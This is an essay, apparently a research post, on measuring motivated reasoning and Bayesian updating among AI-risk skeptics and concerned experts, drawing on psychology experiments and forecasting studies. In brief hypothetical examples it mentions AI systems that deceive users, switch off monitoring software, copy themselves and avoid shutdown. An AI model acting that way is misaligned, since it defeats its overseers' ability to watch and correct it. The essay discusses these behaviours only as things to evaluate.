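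In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) found a different reaction to irrelevant details. Their participants tried to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect, and others described the investigation without helping to identify the thief. People changed their estimates after 76% of the irrelevant clues, often returning to exactly 50% even when earlier evidence strongly favored one suspect. They almost never returned to 50% when the same story included a plain statement that there was no new information.

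Resets of this kind would do little harm in Thaler's test, where 50% is the right answer. They would be a serious problem if researchers showed AI experts an irrelevant story and asked for their estimates of catastrophe again. A skeptic who went from 0.1% towards 50% would look alarmed, and a concerned expert who came down from 80% would look reassured, though both might only have been confused. Researchers can check for such reactions by including neutral questions. Thaler asked about the latitude of the United States and found that people trusted messages on this topic about as much as they trusted good and bad news.

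### Calculating what a Bayesian would believe

Researchers can also give people evidence and calculate how much it should change their minds. In the first study in *Bayesian or biased?*, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political claims was to be true. One claim was that the average worker's wages had risen in Barack Obama's last four years as president. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be correct two-thirds of the time. They later judged all the claims again.

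A participant who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should multiply odds of 1.5 by a likelihood ratio of 2 and arrive at 75%. If they report 80%, they have overshot by five percentage points. Politically biased participants would update too much after welcome signals or too little after unwelcome ones.

This method demands more from participants than Thaler's. They have to state an exact prior, accept the researchers' figure for the reliability of the evidence, remember the signal and do something close to the right arithmetic. In Thaler's test they need only find the middle of their range of guesses, and the Bayesian answer requires no calculation. But a calculated benchmark shows how far people should move and whether they underreact to evidence of every kind.

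Participants in the first study may not have believed that the signals were right two-thirds of the time. In a second study, with 1,004 people, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand let participants estimate the reliability of the signals themselves. Someone who started at 70%, saw TRUE and thought the signals were 80% reliable should have moved to 90%, or to 74% if they thought the signals were only 55% reliable. People generally moved less than their own estimates implied they should.

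Asking people for their own figures brings back the problem of motivated likelihoods. Participants updated their estimate of the signals' reliability after every signal. If someone lowered that estimate because a signal was unwelcome, the benchmark would call for a smaller update from them, and their bias could go undetected.

Neither study found a general tendency to favour welcome signals. The choice of topics may explain why their results differ from Thaler's. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand chose claims with a clear partisan flavour, but none concerned a long-standing conflict such as gun control, where they suggest bias may be stronger. The AI debate has its own camps and reputations, but it is younger than those conflicts, so it is hard to know which set of topics it resembles more.

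### Do skilled reasoners show more bias?

Experts might be better than other people at finding evidence for the conclusion they want. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) describes a well-known experiment by Kahan and colleagues that supported this suspicion. They gave people a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin treatment, people who were good with numbers interpreted it much more accurately than others. When the same figures were about a gun ban, answers split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate people.

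Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 people from a representative American panel and used five political topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better whether or not they liked the answer, but their political bias was about the same as everyone else's. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, but this difference was not statistically significant.

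The bias remained at 8.1 points after Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for what participants already believed about the policy. This is better evidence of a motive than a rating gap, because participants were asked only what the table showed, and good reasons to doubt a study don't change the numbers in it.

In *Bayesian or biased?*, analytic thinkers, meaning participants who solved more of seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, came closer to the Bayesian benchmark. The link was modest, with correlations of about −0.2 between puzzle scores and average distance from the benchmark in percentage points.

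In the first study, participants with low scores tended to do the reverse of what political bias predicts. They moved too far after unwelcome signals and not far enough after welcome ones. The analytic participants mostly avoided this error, so they moved further than the others after welcome signals and less far after unwelcome ones. Without the benchmark, this difference would have made them look more biased.

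These findings weaken the claim that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves. They are weaker evidence about AI experts, whose knowledge comes with a career and a public record, because puzzle scores measure skill in people who may have no special stake in the answer. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, people who knew more about politics had larger rating gaps, perhaps because they also cared more about it. Comparing AI researchers with equally intelligent physicists who have no stake in the debate would be more informative than comparing good and bad puzzle solvers.

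### Questions for AI experts

Researchers cannot use Thaler's test on the probability of an AI catastrophe itself, because nobody knows the answer. They would need it to write the messages from True News and to pay participants for being right. The test would have to use settled facts about which the two camps would prefer opposite answers.

| Question | Skeptics would prefer | Concerned experts would prefer |
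|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction risk in a large survey of AI researchers | Low | High |
| Share of test runs in which a particular AI system deceived its users | Low | High |
| Share of AI researchers who attribute worries about AI mainly to misunderstanding | High | Low |
| Year by which superforecasters in 2022 expected AI to win a mathematical olympiad gold medal | Early | Late |
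| Number of papers accepted at a machine learning conference | Neither | Neither |

If the test includes questions on which skeptics prefer the high answer, a general habit of trusting "greater" will not look like a motive. Comparing the camps also helps account for the reaction that Kieren and Weber found. If alarming messages simply sound more believable, or less, both camps should show this effect, and it will not change the difference between them.

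Experts may already know some of the answers. Fewer than 1% of guesses in Thaler's experiments were exactly right, but many AI researchers could quote a famous survey's median from memory. Someone who knows the answer can identify the source at once, so their trust rating gives no evidence about motive. The organisers should use obscure figures or, better, the results of surveys and safety tests that are complete but not yet public.

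Researchers would also be unwise to guess what each camp wants, since concerned experts may both dread bad news and hope to be proved right. They could ask other members of each camp beforehand which answer they would rather cite in an argument and which they would prefer to be true. If the two differ, Thaler's results suggest that the one they would rather cite will matter more.

If experts' trust ratings varied as much as those of Thaler's participants, a camp would have to supply about 800 ratings for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.3 points. Forty experts could do so by answering 20 questions each. Members of an 11-person panel, as in the 2023 debate, would each have to answer more than 70 questions and would probably work out the purpose of the exercise long before the end.

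### From facts to forecasts

If both camps took the test and each trusted welcome messages 10 points more than unwelcome ones, both would show a bias about facts related to AI risk. That bias could explain very little of their disagreement about catastrophe.

A skeptic and a concerned expert might each guess how often an AI system deceives its users. The skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if the true rate is above their guess and 0.08% if it is below. The concerned expert would say 30% and 20%. Without bias, each gives a 50% chance to a rate above their guess, so their overall estimates are 0.1% and 25%, and their odds differ by a factor of 333. A trust gap of 10 points moves that 50% to 45% for the skeptic and 55% for the concerned expert, on average across the two messages. Their estimates become 0.098% and 25.5%, and the factor rises only to 349, so the trust gap does not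 explain the original disagreement.

A bias of the same size could also explain the whole disagreement if it acted directly and repeatedly on beliefs about catastrophe. Suppose two people start with the same estimate but opposite wishes, and each empty message about catastrophe multiplies one person's odds by 55/45 and the other's by 45/55. After about 15 messages, their odds would differ by a factor of more than 300. Thaler's test measures the bias in a single judgement, and nobody knows how many such judgements went into an expert's estimate or how often the expert later corrected them.

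An expert who showed no gap on the factual questions could still be biased about catastrophe. Kunda's account predicts that wishes have more influence where evidence is vague, and a published rate of deception is much less vague than the prospects for humanity in 2100. People may also take more care with a question when they know they will soon learn the answer.

Researchers could check whether the experts with the largest trust gaps also have the most extreme estimates within their camp. In the political results, similarly, the people whose guesses erred in their party's favour were the most biased. But the estimate could have caused the bias. An expert who honestly arrived at 60% and then defended that figure in public for ten years would have a strong reason to want the next survey to support it.

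## Experiments that assign the motive or hide the result

Thaler's test does not detect a motive that shaped someone's beliefs before the message arrived. Researchers can detect this kind of influence by creating a motive and randomly assigning it. Honest priors will then be equal on average across the two groups, so different priors cannot explain a gap between people who were given the motive and people who were not, whereas they could in Little's equivalence proof.

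Researchers can also hide a study's result while people judge its methods, without trying to change what those people want to be true. Someone who doesn't know the result can't mark the study down for a finding they dislike.

### A randomly assigned loyalty

Democrats and Republicans follow different news, so they know different facts. A Democrat who accepts a claim that favors Democrats may simply have heard more true claims of that kind. To rule out this explanation, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, randomly assigned people new loyalties in two experiments with 1,411 American adults.

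The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes one such experiment with over 600 participants. The researchers gave them a fake personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether a series of statements were true. Some statements flattered Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others flattered Greece.

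The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true statements from false ones (truth sensitivity) from how readily they accept statements in general (the acceptance threshold). Suppose a member of Team Spain accepts 70% of the true statements that flatter Spain and 50% of the false ones, but only 50% of the true statements that flatter Greece and 30% of the false ones. Their truth sensitivity is the same for both countries, but their threshold is lower for statements that flatter Spain. Hubeny and colleagues found that people had a lower threshold for statements that suited their assigned team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

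If the participants had been real Spaniards and Greeks, a difference in thresholds would have been much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning. Someone who grew up hearing good things about Spain may honestly find even false compliments to it plausible. Random assignment makes that explanation very unlikely here.

However, the assignment itself may have given participants information. People who think well of themselves and have just learned that they resemble Spaniards have some reason to think better of Spain, so they could accept compliments to Spain without wanting them to be true. Researchers could check this by telling some participants that a coin toss had decided their team. If those participants still favoured their team, the supposed resemblance could not be the reason. Some participants may also have been cheering for their team instead of saying what they believed, as Thaler's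 participants could do at little cost.

### Rules that people want to be false

A wish can also affect how carefully people look for evidence. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, studied this with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to pick which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people pick the 4, which cannot break it, and overlook the 7. Usually only about 20% of people solve the puzzle.

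In their first experiment, 44 Cornell undergraduates answered questions about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and their answers sorted them clearly into a high and a low group. The students then read about a supposed study of monks and rabbis and had to test a rule about it. The rule, assigned at random, was either that everyone with highly changeable emotions had died early or that everyone with steady emotions had. For 24 of the students, the rule implied that people like them die young.

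Students could turn over two of four cards, which read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". Among students whose own group the rule threatened, 46% chose both correct cards, compared with 10% of the other 20 students. Nearly everyone picked the correct group card, so the difference came from the "late death" card. A simple liking for cheerful cards cannot explain this, because all the students saw the same four. The 36-point gap is large, but with so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 60 points.

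The threatened students may also have had honest grounds for doubt. A student whose grandparents all lived to 90 has some evidence against a rule that people with their temperament die young, but much less against the same rule about people with a different temperament. Earlier experiments found that people solve the puzzle more often when they suspect the rule is false. So although the random choice of rule made the two groups alike in general, they may not have found their rules equally believable.

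This problem is worse in the second experiment, where 80 students tested stereotypes they had suggested themselves, such as "All women are bad drivers". When testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% found the right cards. The figure was 16% for negative stereotypes about other groups, 14% for positive ones about their own group and 20% for positive ones about other groups. Familiarity cannot explain this pattern, since it should have helped with positive stereotypes too. But the experiment did not assign students to their groups, and a woman who drives well already knows that the rule about women drivers is false.

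In both experiments, people with a motive to reject the rule reasoned better than the other participants. Dawson and colleagues think that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one, and that asking the second question leads them to look at the relevant evidence. A skeptic who wants a warning about AI to be wrong may therefore be the first to find a real flaw in it, and a concerned expert may be the first to find one in a reassuring study. To show that a motive affected the reasoning, an observer would need to know whether the same person would have missed that flaw in a study they liked.

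### Judging the methods before the result

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, made this comparison possible by asking some people to judge a study before they knew its result. Celniker's doctoral dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), describes in detail the four experiments, which had 4,010 participants in total.

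Two of the experiments were about the death penalty. Participants first reported their preference (how much they supported it) and their belief (how well they thought it deterred violent crime). They then read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where one state in each pair had the death penalty and the other did not. A randomly chosen half rated the study's methods without knowing its result. The other half first learned that the death penalty state had the lower murder rate in eight of the ten pairs. Both halves answered the same eight questions, such as whether ten pairs were enough and whether the murder rate was a good measure of violent crime.

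The blind ratings serve as a baseline. If people who doubt deterrence are just harder to please, or dislike comparisons between states, they should give low ratings whether or not they know the result. This table gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the larger death penalty experiment, which had 912 people in its analysis. "Weak" and "strong" mean one standard deviation below and above the average belief.

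| Earlier belief in deterrence | Rated without the result | Rated with the result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.22 | 4.11 | −1.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 | −0.49 |
| Strong | 5.19 | 5.32 | +0.13 |

Doubters and believers rated the study equally well when they hadn't seen its result. Once they knew the result, doubters rated the study more than a point lower than believers did. Almost all of the difference came from people marking the study down when its result contradicted them, rather than marking it up when they agreed.

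The baseline is most useful when the camps have different standards. In the last experiment, 1,762 people judged a summary of earlier research on whether liberals or conservatives are more politically biased. Even without seeing the result, people who felt warmer towards liberals rated the methods higher, by 0.04 points for each step on a 20-point scale of feeling. The figure was 0.11 among people who read that conservatives were more biased, and −0.06 among those who read that liberals were. Measured from the baseline, the result flattering to conservatives changed the figure by 0.10, and the result flattering to liberals changed it by 0.07. Without the baseline, the result flattering to liberals would seem to have distorted the ratings more, because 0.11 is further from zero than −0.06.

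Biased ratings had little effect on what people ended up believing. In the larger death penalty experiment, people with weak beliefs in deterrence moved 0.25 points further towards the study's conclusion, on a 7-point scale, if they had rated the methods blind. In the other experiments, blinding did not significantly increase how far people changed their minds.

### How much preference adds to belief

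The difference between blind and informed ratings shows that the result influenced people's judgement of the methods, but not that they wanted a particular result. An honest Bayesian will also trust a study less after a result they find improbable. In the earlier calculation about deterrence, trust fell about twice as far after an unexpected result as it rose after an expected one, so honest updating could explain some of the lopsidedness in the table.

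Celniker considers the effect of belief a bias too, since a study's result has no bearing on whether ten pairs of states are enough. The argument is good for specific questions, but two of the eight questions asked more generally whether the data were helpful and the results valid. People who gave a low mark on one question also tended to give low marks on the others, so many may have been reporting an overall impression.

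An effect of preference among people with the same belief would be a clearer sign of motive, but this effect was small. In the larger death penalty experiment, preference alone explained 8% of the otherwise unexplained variation in how the result affected ratings. When the analysis also included belief, preference explained 1% and belief 2%. Belief and the blinding together explained 20% of all the variation in ratings, and adding preference raised this to 21%.

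The other experiments were less consistent. Only belief had a statistically significant effect of its own in the smaller death penalty experiment, and only preference did in an experiment on trigger warnings, which alert readers to distressing material. The last experiment found separate effects of political feelings and beliefs about bias, though most of their influence again overlapped. *Of preferences and priors* concludes that preferences and beliefs biased people's ratings independently.

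Even the remaining 1% could come from belief. Support for the death penalty and belief in deterrence had a correlation of 0.76, and a single question cannot measure anyone's belief exactly. Suppose that only belief affects ratings, but a fifth of the variation in answers to the belief question is noise. Preference would then appear to explain almost half as much as belief does, because it is correlated with the part of belief that the question missed. The larger death penalty experiment found a similar result. The same problem could make belief look important if only preference mattered. Asking several questions about each would reduce the noise, but no statistical adjustment can fully separate two things that nearly always go together.

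The larger death penalty experiment also found little evidence that feelings produced the bias. Participants reported their mood just before rating the study, and mood explained almost none of the effect. People with strong moral convictions seemed somewhat more biased, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

### Motives that nobody can assign

Experimenters cannot randomly assign AI experts to work at an AI company, own shares in it or have a ten-year record of public warnings to defend. Comparing employees with outsiders is a poor substitute, because employees may know about unreleased models and may have taken the job because they already thought the risk was low. Employees who resign in protest skew the comparison the other way, because they leave when they think the risk is high.

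Motives are sometimes assigned by chance outside an experiment. If a safety fund had more good applicants than money and chose among them by lottery, researchers could compare the winners' and losers' estimates of the risk a year later. The two groups would have started with the same honest priors on average. But the winners would also have spent the year reading about AI risk with worried colleagues, so even a clear difference would not isolate the effect of the motive.

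Organisers could also assign a weaker motive, for example by having experts argue for a randomly chosen side in a debate and then asking for their private estimates. This resembles the experiment by Little and Nunnari in which people had to argue for a position. Such a debate would test whether an hour of advocacy can bias an expert, but not how a career of advocacy affects one. An average effect across a group also would not identify which members had engaged in motivated reasoning.

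### A blinded study of AI experts

Hiding results is much easier. Both camps could judge the design of an AI safety evaluation before learning what it found. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a company plans to put its new model through 400 simulated office jobs to see whether it will often switch off monitoring software that gets in the way of a task. Researchers recruit 120 skeptics and 120 concerned experts, and ask each how likely the model is to do this and which result they would prefer. They then randomly divide each camp into three groups, who all read the same description of the methods. One group rates the design without seeing a result. Before rating it, the second group reads that the model often switched off the software, and the third reads that it almost never did. The researchers would have to invent at least one of these results and correct it immediately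 afterwards.

Each expert's rating is the probability that the test is reliable. As in the earlier calculation about deterrence, everyone starts at 50%, a reliable test is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is right half the time. Typical skeptics put the chance that the model often switches off the software at 20%, and typical concerned experts put it at 80%. A few people in each camp put it at 50%.

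| Experts | No result | Alarming result | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical skeptics | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Typical concerned experts | 50% | 60% | 34% |
| Undecided skeptics, if only priors matter | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Undecided concerned experts, if only priors matter | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Undecided skeptics, if only motives matter | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Undecided concerned experts, if only motives matter | 50% | 60% | 34% |

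People with those beliefs who follow Bayes' rule would produce the first two rows, even though the rows look like bias. Motivated experts could produce them too.

The undecided experts' ratings can distinguish these explanations. Both results should surprise these experts equally, so their ratings should stay at 50% if only priors matter. If undecided skeptics rate the alarming result lower and undecided concerned experts rate the reassuring one lower, their beliefs about the model cannot be the reason.

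A third possibility is that skeptics rate the design at 35% in all three groups and concerned experts rate it at 60%. The camps would then disagree about this kind of test whatever the result. A skeptic might think, for instance, that simulated office jobs reveal little about real ones. If experts rated the design only after learning the result, this disagreement could easily look like a reaction to the result.

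Honest experts could still show the same pattern as motivated ones if they had different ideas about how tests go wrong. Suppose an undecided skeptic thinks an unreliable test would report the alarming result 80% of the time. They should lower their rating of the test to 38% after an alarming result and raise it to 71% after a reassuring one, even if they don't care which is true. The researchers should therefore ask experts beforehand what a flawed version of the test would tend to find, although a motive may already have shaped the answer, as with any likelihood.

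The undecided members of a camp may also have the weakest motives, so a null result among them would not rule out motivated reasoning in their more committed colleagues. There may also be too few of them. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 16-point drop would take about 40 undecided skeptics in each of the two groups. Detecting a 4-point drop would take more than 600 per group, which is probably more than the field could supply.

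### Experts who guess the result

Blinding fails if experts can work out the result from the methods. Most members of the public have no idea what a comparison of ten pairs of states will show, but AI experts know which kinds of test tend to produce alarming headlines, and they may recognise a particular evaluation from its description.

Suppose a motivated skeptic in the example reads the design and becomes 80% sure that the result is alarming. If they mark the design down in proportion to their suspicion, their blind rating will be about 39% (0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 60 = 39.2). Colleagues who know the result is alarming give the design 34%. The gap between blind and informed ratings shrinks from 16 points to about 5, and most of the bias looks like a principled objection to the method.

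Researchers should therefore ask the blinded experts, after they have rated the design, to guess the result and say how sure they are. If most skeptics guess correctly, their ratings are not a usable baseline. It would be better to choose evaluations that nobody has run yet. Experts would still have expectations about the result, but they could not have heard it from a colleague. Some scientific journals already accept studies, as registered reports, on the strength of their methods before anyone knows the result. Researchers could also try out several designs on other experts first and keep those on which the guesses were most evenly split.

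## Comparing promised updates with actual ones

Before an event, experts can commit to how much they would change their minds under each possible outcome. After the event, researchers ask for their views again. An expert who updates less than promised cannot blame an unusual prior or a low opinion of the evidence, because the expert already took both into account when making the promise.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-wrote FRI's report on the 2023 debate, made this comparison in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book draws on almost 20 years of forecasts by specialists in politics and economics.

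### Political experts who lost their bets

Tetlock asked experts how confident they were in their own view of what drives events, how likely a particular outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule turns these three figures into a promise to change that confidence by a specific amount if the outcome occurs.

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory about a country's politics, which is odds of 4 to 1. The expert gives the government a 90% chance of winning the next election if the theory is right and a 40% chance if the rival theory is right. If the government wins, the expert should multiply the original odds by 0.9/0.4 and become 90% confident. If it loses, the expert should multiply the original odds by 0.1/0.6 and fall to 40%.

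Tetlock sorted the experts by their style of thinking, using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes combine many small ones and are more self-critical. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes made 59% of the change that Bayes' rule required after a failed forecast, and hedgehogs made 19%. After a successful forecast, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%. This table applies those averages to the election example.

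| | Confidence after a win | Confidence after a loss | Average, weighted by the expert's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Typical fox | 86% | 56% | 80% |
| Typical hedgehog | 88% | 72% | 85% |

Foxes updated less than they had promised, by about the same proportion whether events supported or contradicted their theories, so they were slow to change their minds but did not favour their own theories. Hedgehogs did favour theirs, and their confidence would tend to grow even if their theories did not deserve it. This is asymmetric updating, measured against the experts' own figures. Neither the 2023 debate nor the Harvard polls could establish it.

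Some of the asymmetry may have nothing to do with motives. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. In the election example, a loss should divide the odds by 6, while a win should multiply them by only 2.25. People who make bold predictions get stronger evidence when they are wrong than when they are right, and hedgehogs made bolder predictions than foxes. But *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) also notes that hedgehogs sometimes moved in the wrong direction, which underreaction cannot explain.

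Experts may also have misjudged the rival theory. If its supporters would actually have given the government a 70% chance of winning, a loss should have reduced the expert's confidence only to 57%. But a win should then have raised it only to 84%, so this mistake would not explain why hedgehogs responded so readily to success.

Poor memory may also explain why some experts don't update. Many experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. People who think they were right all along see no reason to update, so researchers should show them their original answers before asking for new ones.

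### Seven defences of a failed forecast

LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used when events went against them. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Defence | A skeptic after an alarming result | A concerned expert after a reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| The event was not a proper test | No real user would give the model those instructions | The testers used a weaker model than the forecast assumed |
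| An outside shock interfered | A theft of secret model weights caused it | A recession cut investment in AI |
| It almost went the other way | The safeguards nearly worked | A model nearly escaped |
| The forecast was wrong only on timing | Progress will stall later | The danger will appear later |
| The future is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast technology | Nobody can forecast technology |
| It was the right mistake to make | A false alarm would have delayed useful products | Warning too early is better than warning too late |
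| It was bad luck | A 5% chance came up | A 5% chance came up |

Tetlock took some of these defences seriously and devoted a chapter to the hedgehogs' side of the argument. Some defences are plainly true on occasion. A coup can fail by a few hours, and a forecast of what will happen if taxes rise is not wrong just because taxes stay the same.

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that explaining away a failed prediction can be rational. A prediction depends on a theory and on further assumptions, and when it fails, people should mainly doubt whichever they were less sure of. Suppose a concerned expert is 80% sure that a new AI system seeks power and 60% sure that a planned test for power-seeking works. The test has a 95% chance of a positive result if it works and the system seeks power, and a 5% chance otherwise. After a negative result, the expert's confidence that the system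 seeks power should fall from 80% to 63%, and confidence that the test works should fall from 60% to 27%.

The promise of 63% already allows for the possibility that the test doesn't work. If the expert instead stays at 80% and blames the test, they count the same excuse twice. But if they had never considered that the test might not work, they would have promised to fall to 17%. If they realized this only afterwards, they could reasonably stop at 63%, breaking their promise for a good reason. They should also admit that the original promise was overconfident.

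Whether an expert can reasonably say that a forecast was wrong only on timing depends on how much risk they predicted. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers two theories about whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in response to new arms for Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and under the second it has no chance. Someone who starts with even odds should still put the first theory at 48.5% after three deliveries without an attack. Likewise, an AI expert who gave each new model a 2% chance of causing a disaster can stay almost as worried after three harmless ones, but an expert who gave the third model a 90% chance cannot.

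Tetlock looked for signs that would distinguish sincere defences from convenient ones. When he gave forecasters partial credit for near misses, the hedgehogs caught up with the foxes only if he made the credit implausibly large. Experts also excused their own failed forecasts as near misses but, according to Collins, almost never excused a rival's that way. Hedgehogs tended to see the distant past as inevitable but the recent past, in which their own forecasts had failed, as full of accidents.

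Hedgehogs argued that evidence against an established belief should meet a high standard, which is reasonable. If this principle was why they resisted changing their minds, good evidence should have moved them much more than poor evidence. But they distinguished between the two less than foxes did, which a high standard of evidence does not easily explain. Confirmation bias could produce this result even without hedgehogs wanting their beliefs to be true.

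### Conditional forecasts about AI

FRI asked the participants in the 2023 debate for promises much like Tetlock's, in the form of conditional forecasts. In these, a person states the probability they would give a claim if a particular event happened. Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen before 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these. FRI then turned the most promising ones into four questions that were more rigorous, and participants spent about an hour on each. Someone who later departs from a ten-minute forecast may just have given the question more thought.

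Rosenberg and colleagues use two examples to show how much people expected to learn from the better cruxes.

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of existential catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not happen | 29.7% | 0.41% |

Both examples are consistent with Bayes' rule. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. For the skeptic, 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0. The concerned participant's event would be reassuring, while the skeptic's would be alarming.

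People can easily forget how they promised to update if an event didn't happen. If 2030 arrives without the reassuring event, the concerned participant's estimate should rise to 29.7%, although there may be no news to prompt the change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public file of the forecasts, contains only each person's current estimate, the chance of the event and the estimate if it happens. Researchers can use these to calculate the estimate if it doesn't happen, and to identify impossible promises. If someone's estimate is 10%, and they give an event a 50% chance and say it would raise their estimate to 30%, their estimate would have to fall to −10% if it didn't happen.

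An expert can also promise not to update. Eve, a skeptic who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 3%, gave a 15% chance to a future in which AI was behind at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people. Eve said their estimate would still be 3% in that case. If this happens and Eve's estimate doesn't change, critics may see denial, but Eve will have kept the promise.

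### How large a change a skeptic can expect

Carlsmith's limit on expected increases means that a skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. A 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1% (0.1 × 1%), so the estimate would have to fall to zero in every other case. The same limit applies to a concerned expert at 99% who might fall to 90%, because that would raise the expert's probability of safety tenfold, from 1% to 10%.

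This makes promises of large updates hard to check. The median skeptic in 2023 said they would raise their own estimate to 1% if the typical superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk reached 5%. A coherent skeptic starting from 0.1% must have thought the superforecaster's estimate had at most a 10% chance of reaching 5%. On that estimate, there was at least a 90% chance that researchers would never be able to test the promise. In that case, they could only check whether people who started at 0.1% had moved down by a small fraction of that.

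An expert who updates as promised may still be influenced by a motive. In Little's model, the expert whose wishful thinking lowered an honest estimate of 10% to 2.2% would promise to raise it to 6.25% after a warning sign, and would then do so. Tetlock's method can detect motives that start to bias an expert's judgment, or bias it more strongly, when unwelcome evidence arrives.

### Different readings of the same event

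Two people can update differently on the same event and both do what they promised. One of the best cruxes in 2023 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would take such a finding as the practical demonstration they had asked for. Concerned participants would learn more if there were no such finding, because several years of progress without these abilities would count against their theory.

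Even the answer to this question would not bring the camps much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would reduce the gap in the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average. They also found questions whose answers would be expected to push the camps further apart.

A serious but contained accident could move two experts in opposite directions. Suppose a concerned expert at 25% thinks such accidents are twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while a skeptic at 1% thinks they are half as likely, because they prompt governments to act in time. After an accident, the concerned expert should rise to 40% and the skeptic should fall to 0.5%. Each would seem to be twisting the news to suit their side, unless there was a record of them giving these interpretations before the accident.

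The camps might also disagree about whether the event had happened. If a model copied itself during a test, a skeptic might object that the testers had told it to, and a concerned expert might reply that the question was only about its abilities. Both camps should therefore agree on the exact wording of the question and on a person to settle disputes before anyone makes a forecast.

### Predictable drift

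Most experts have never made a conditional forecast, but many have given several estimates over the years. Researchers can check these for drift, since a Bayesian's estimates should neither rise nor fall on average.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith argues that people who think catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as evidence comes in, so a steady increase in their worry is a warning sign. The main exception is a small risk that depends on something likely but not certain. For example, a skeptic might see a 70% chance of AGI by 2050, a 1% chance of catastrophe if it arrives and no chance if it doesn't. Their estimate is 0.7% now and will probably rise, but only to 1% if AGI arrives.

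If a risk depends on an event, learning that the event will happen should raise someone's estimate of the risk to at most the original estimate divided by the event's probability. In 2023, the median skeptic forecast was a 90% chance of AI that outperforms people in most fields by 2100, and the median final estimate of catastrophe risk was 0.12%. A skeptic who held both views and learned that such AI would arrive should move to about 0.13% at most. A concerned participant with that camp's medians of 88% and 20% should move to about 23% at most. A skeptic who jumped to 5% would need another reason, such as how early the AI arrived or how it behaved.

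Such a jump, say from 0.1% to 10% in a year, does not show whether the skeptic's earlier or later estimate was badly reasoned. Carlsmith does not want people to keep an old figure for the sake of consistency, and says that someone who has made that jump should simply say "oops".

Comparing many experts does not solve the problem either. If 50 people raise their estimates after the same impressive model is released, they have all responded to one event. A fair test of drift needs many separate questions, some that turn out one way and some the other.

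### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that does not require knowing the right likelihood ratios. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when someone is certain. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people should not keep changing their minds a great deal without becoming more certain.

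Consider someone whose estimates of catastrophe go from 10% to 30%, then to 15%, then to 25%. The movement is:

0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0725

Uncertainty rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, an increase of 0.0975. This counts as a negative fall, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.17. For a Bayesian, this excess would average zero.

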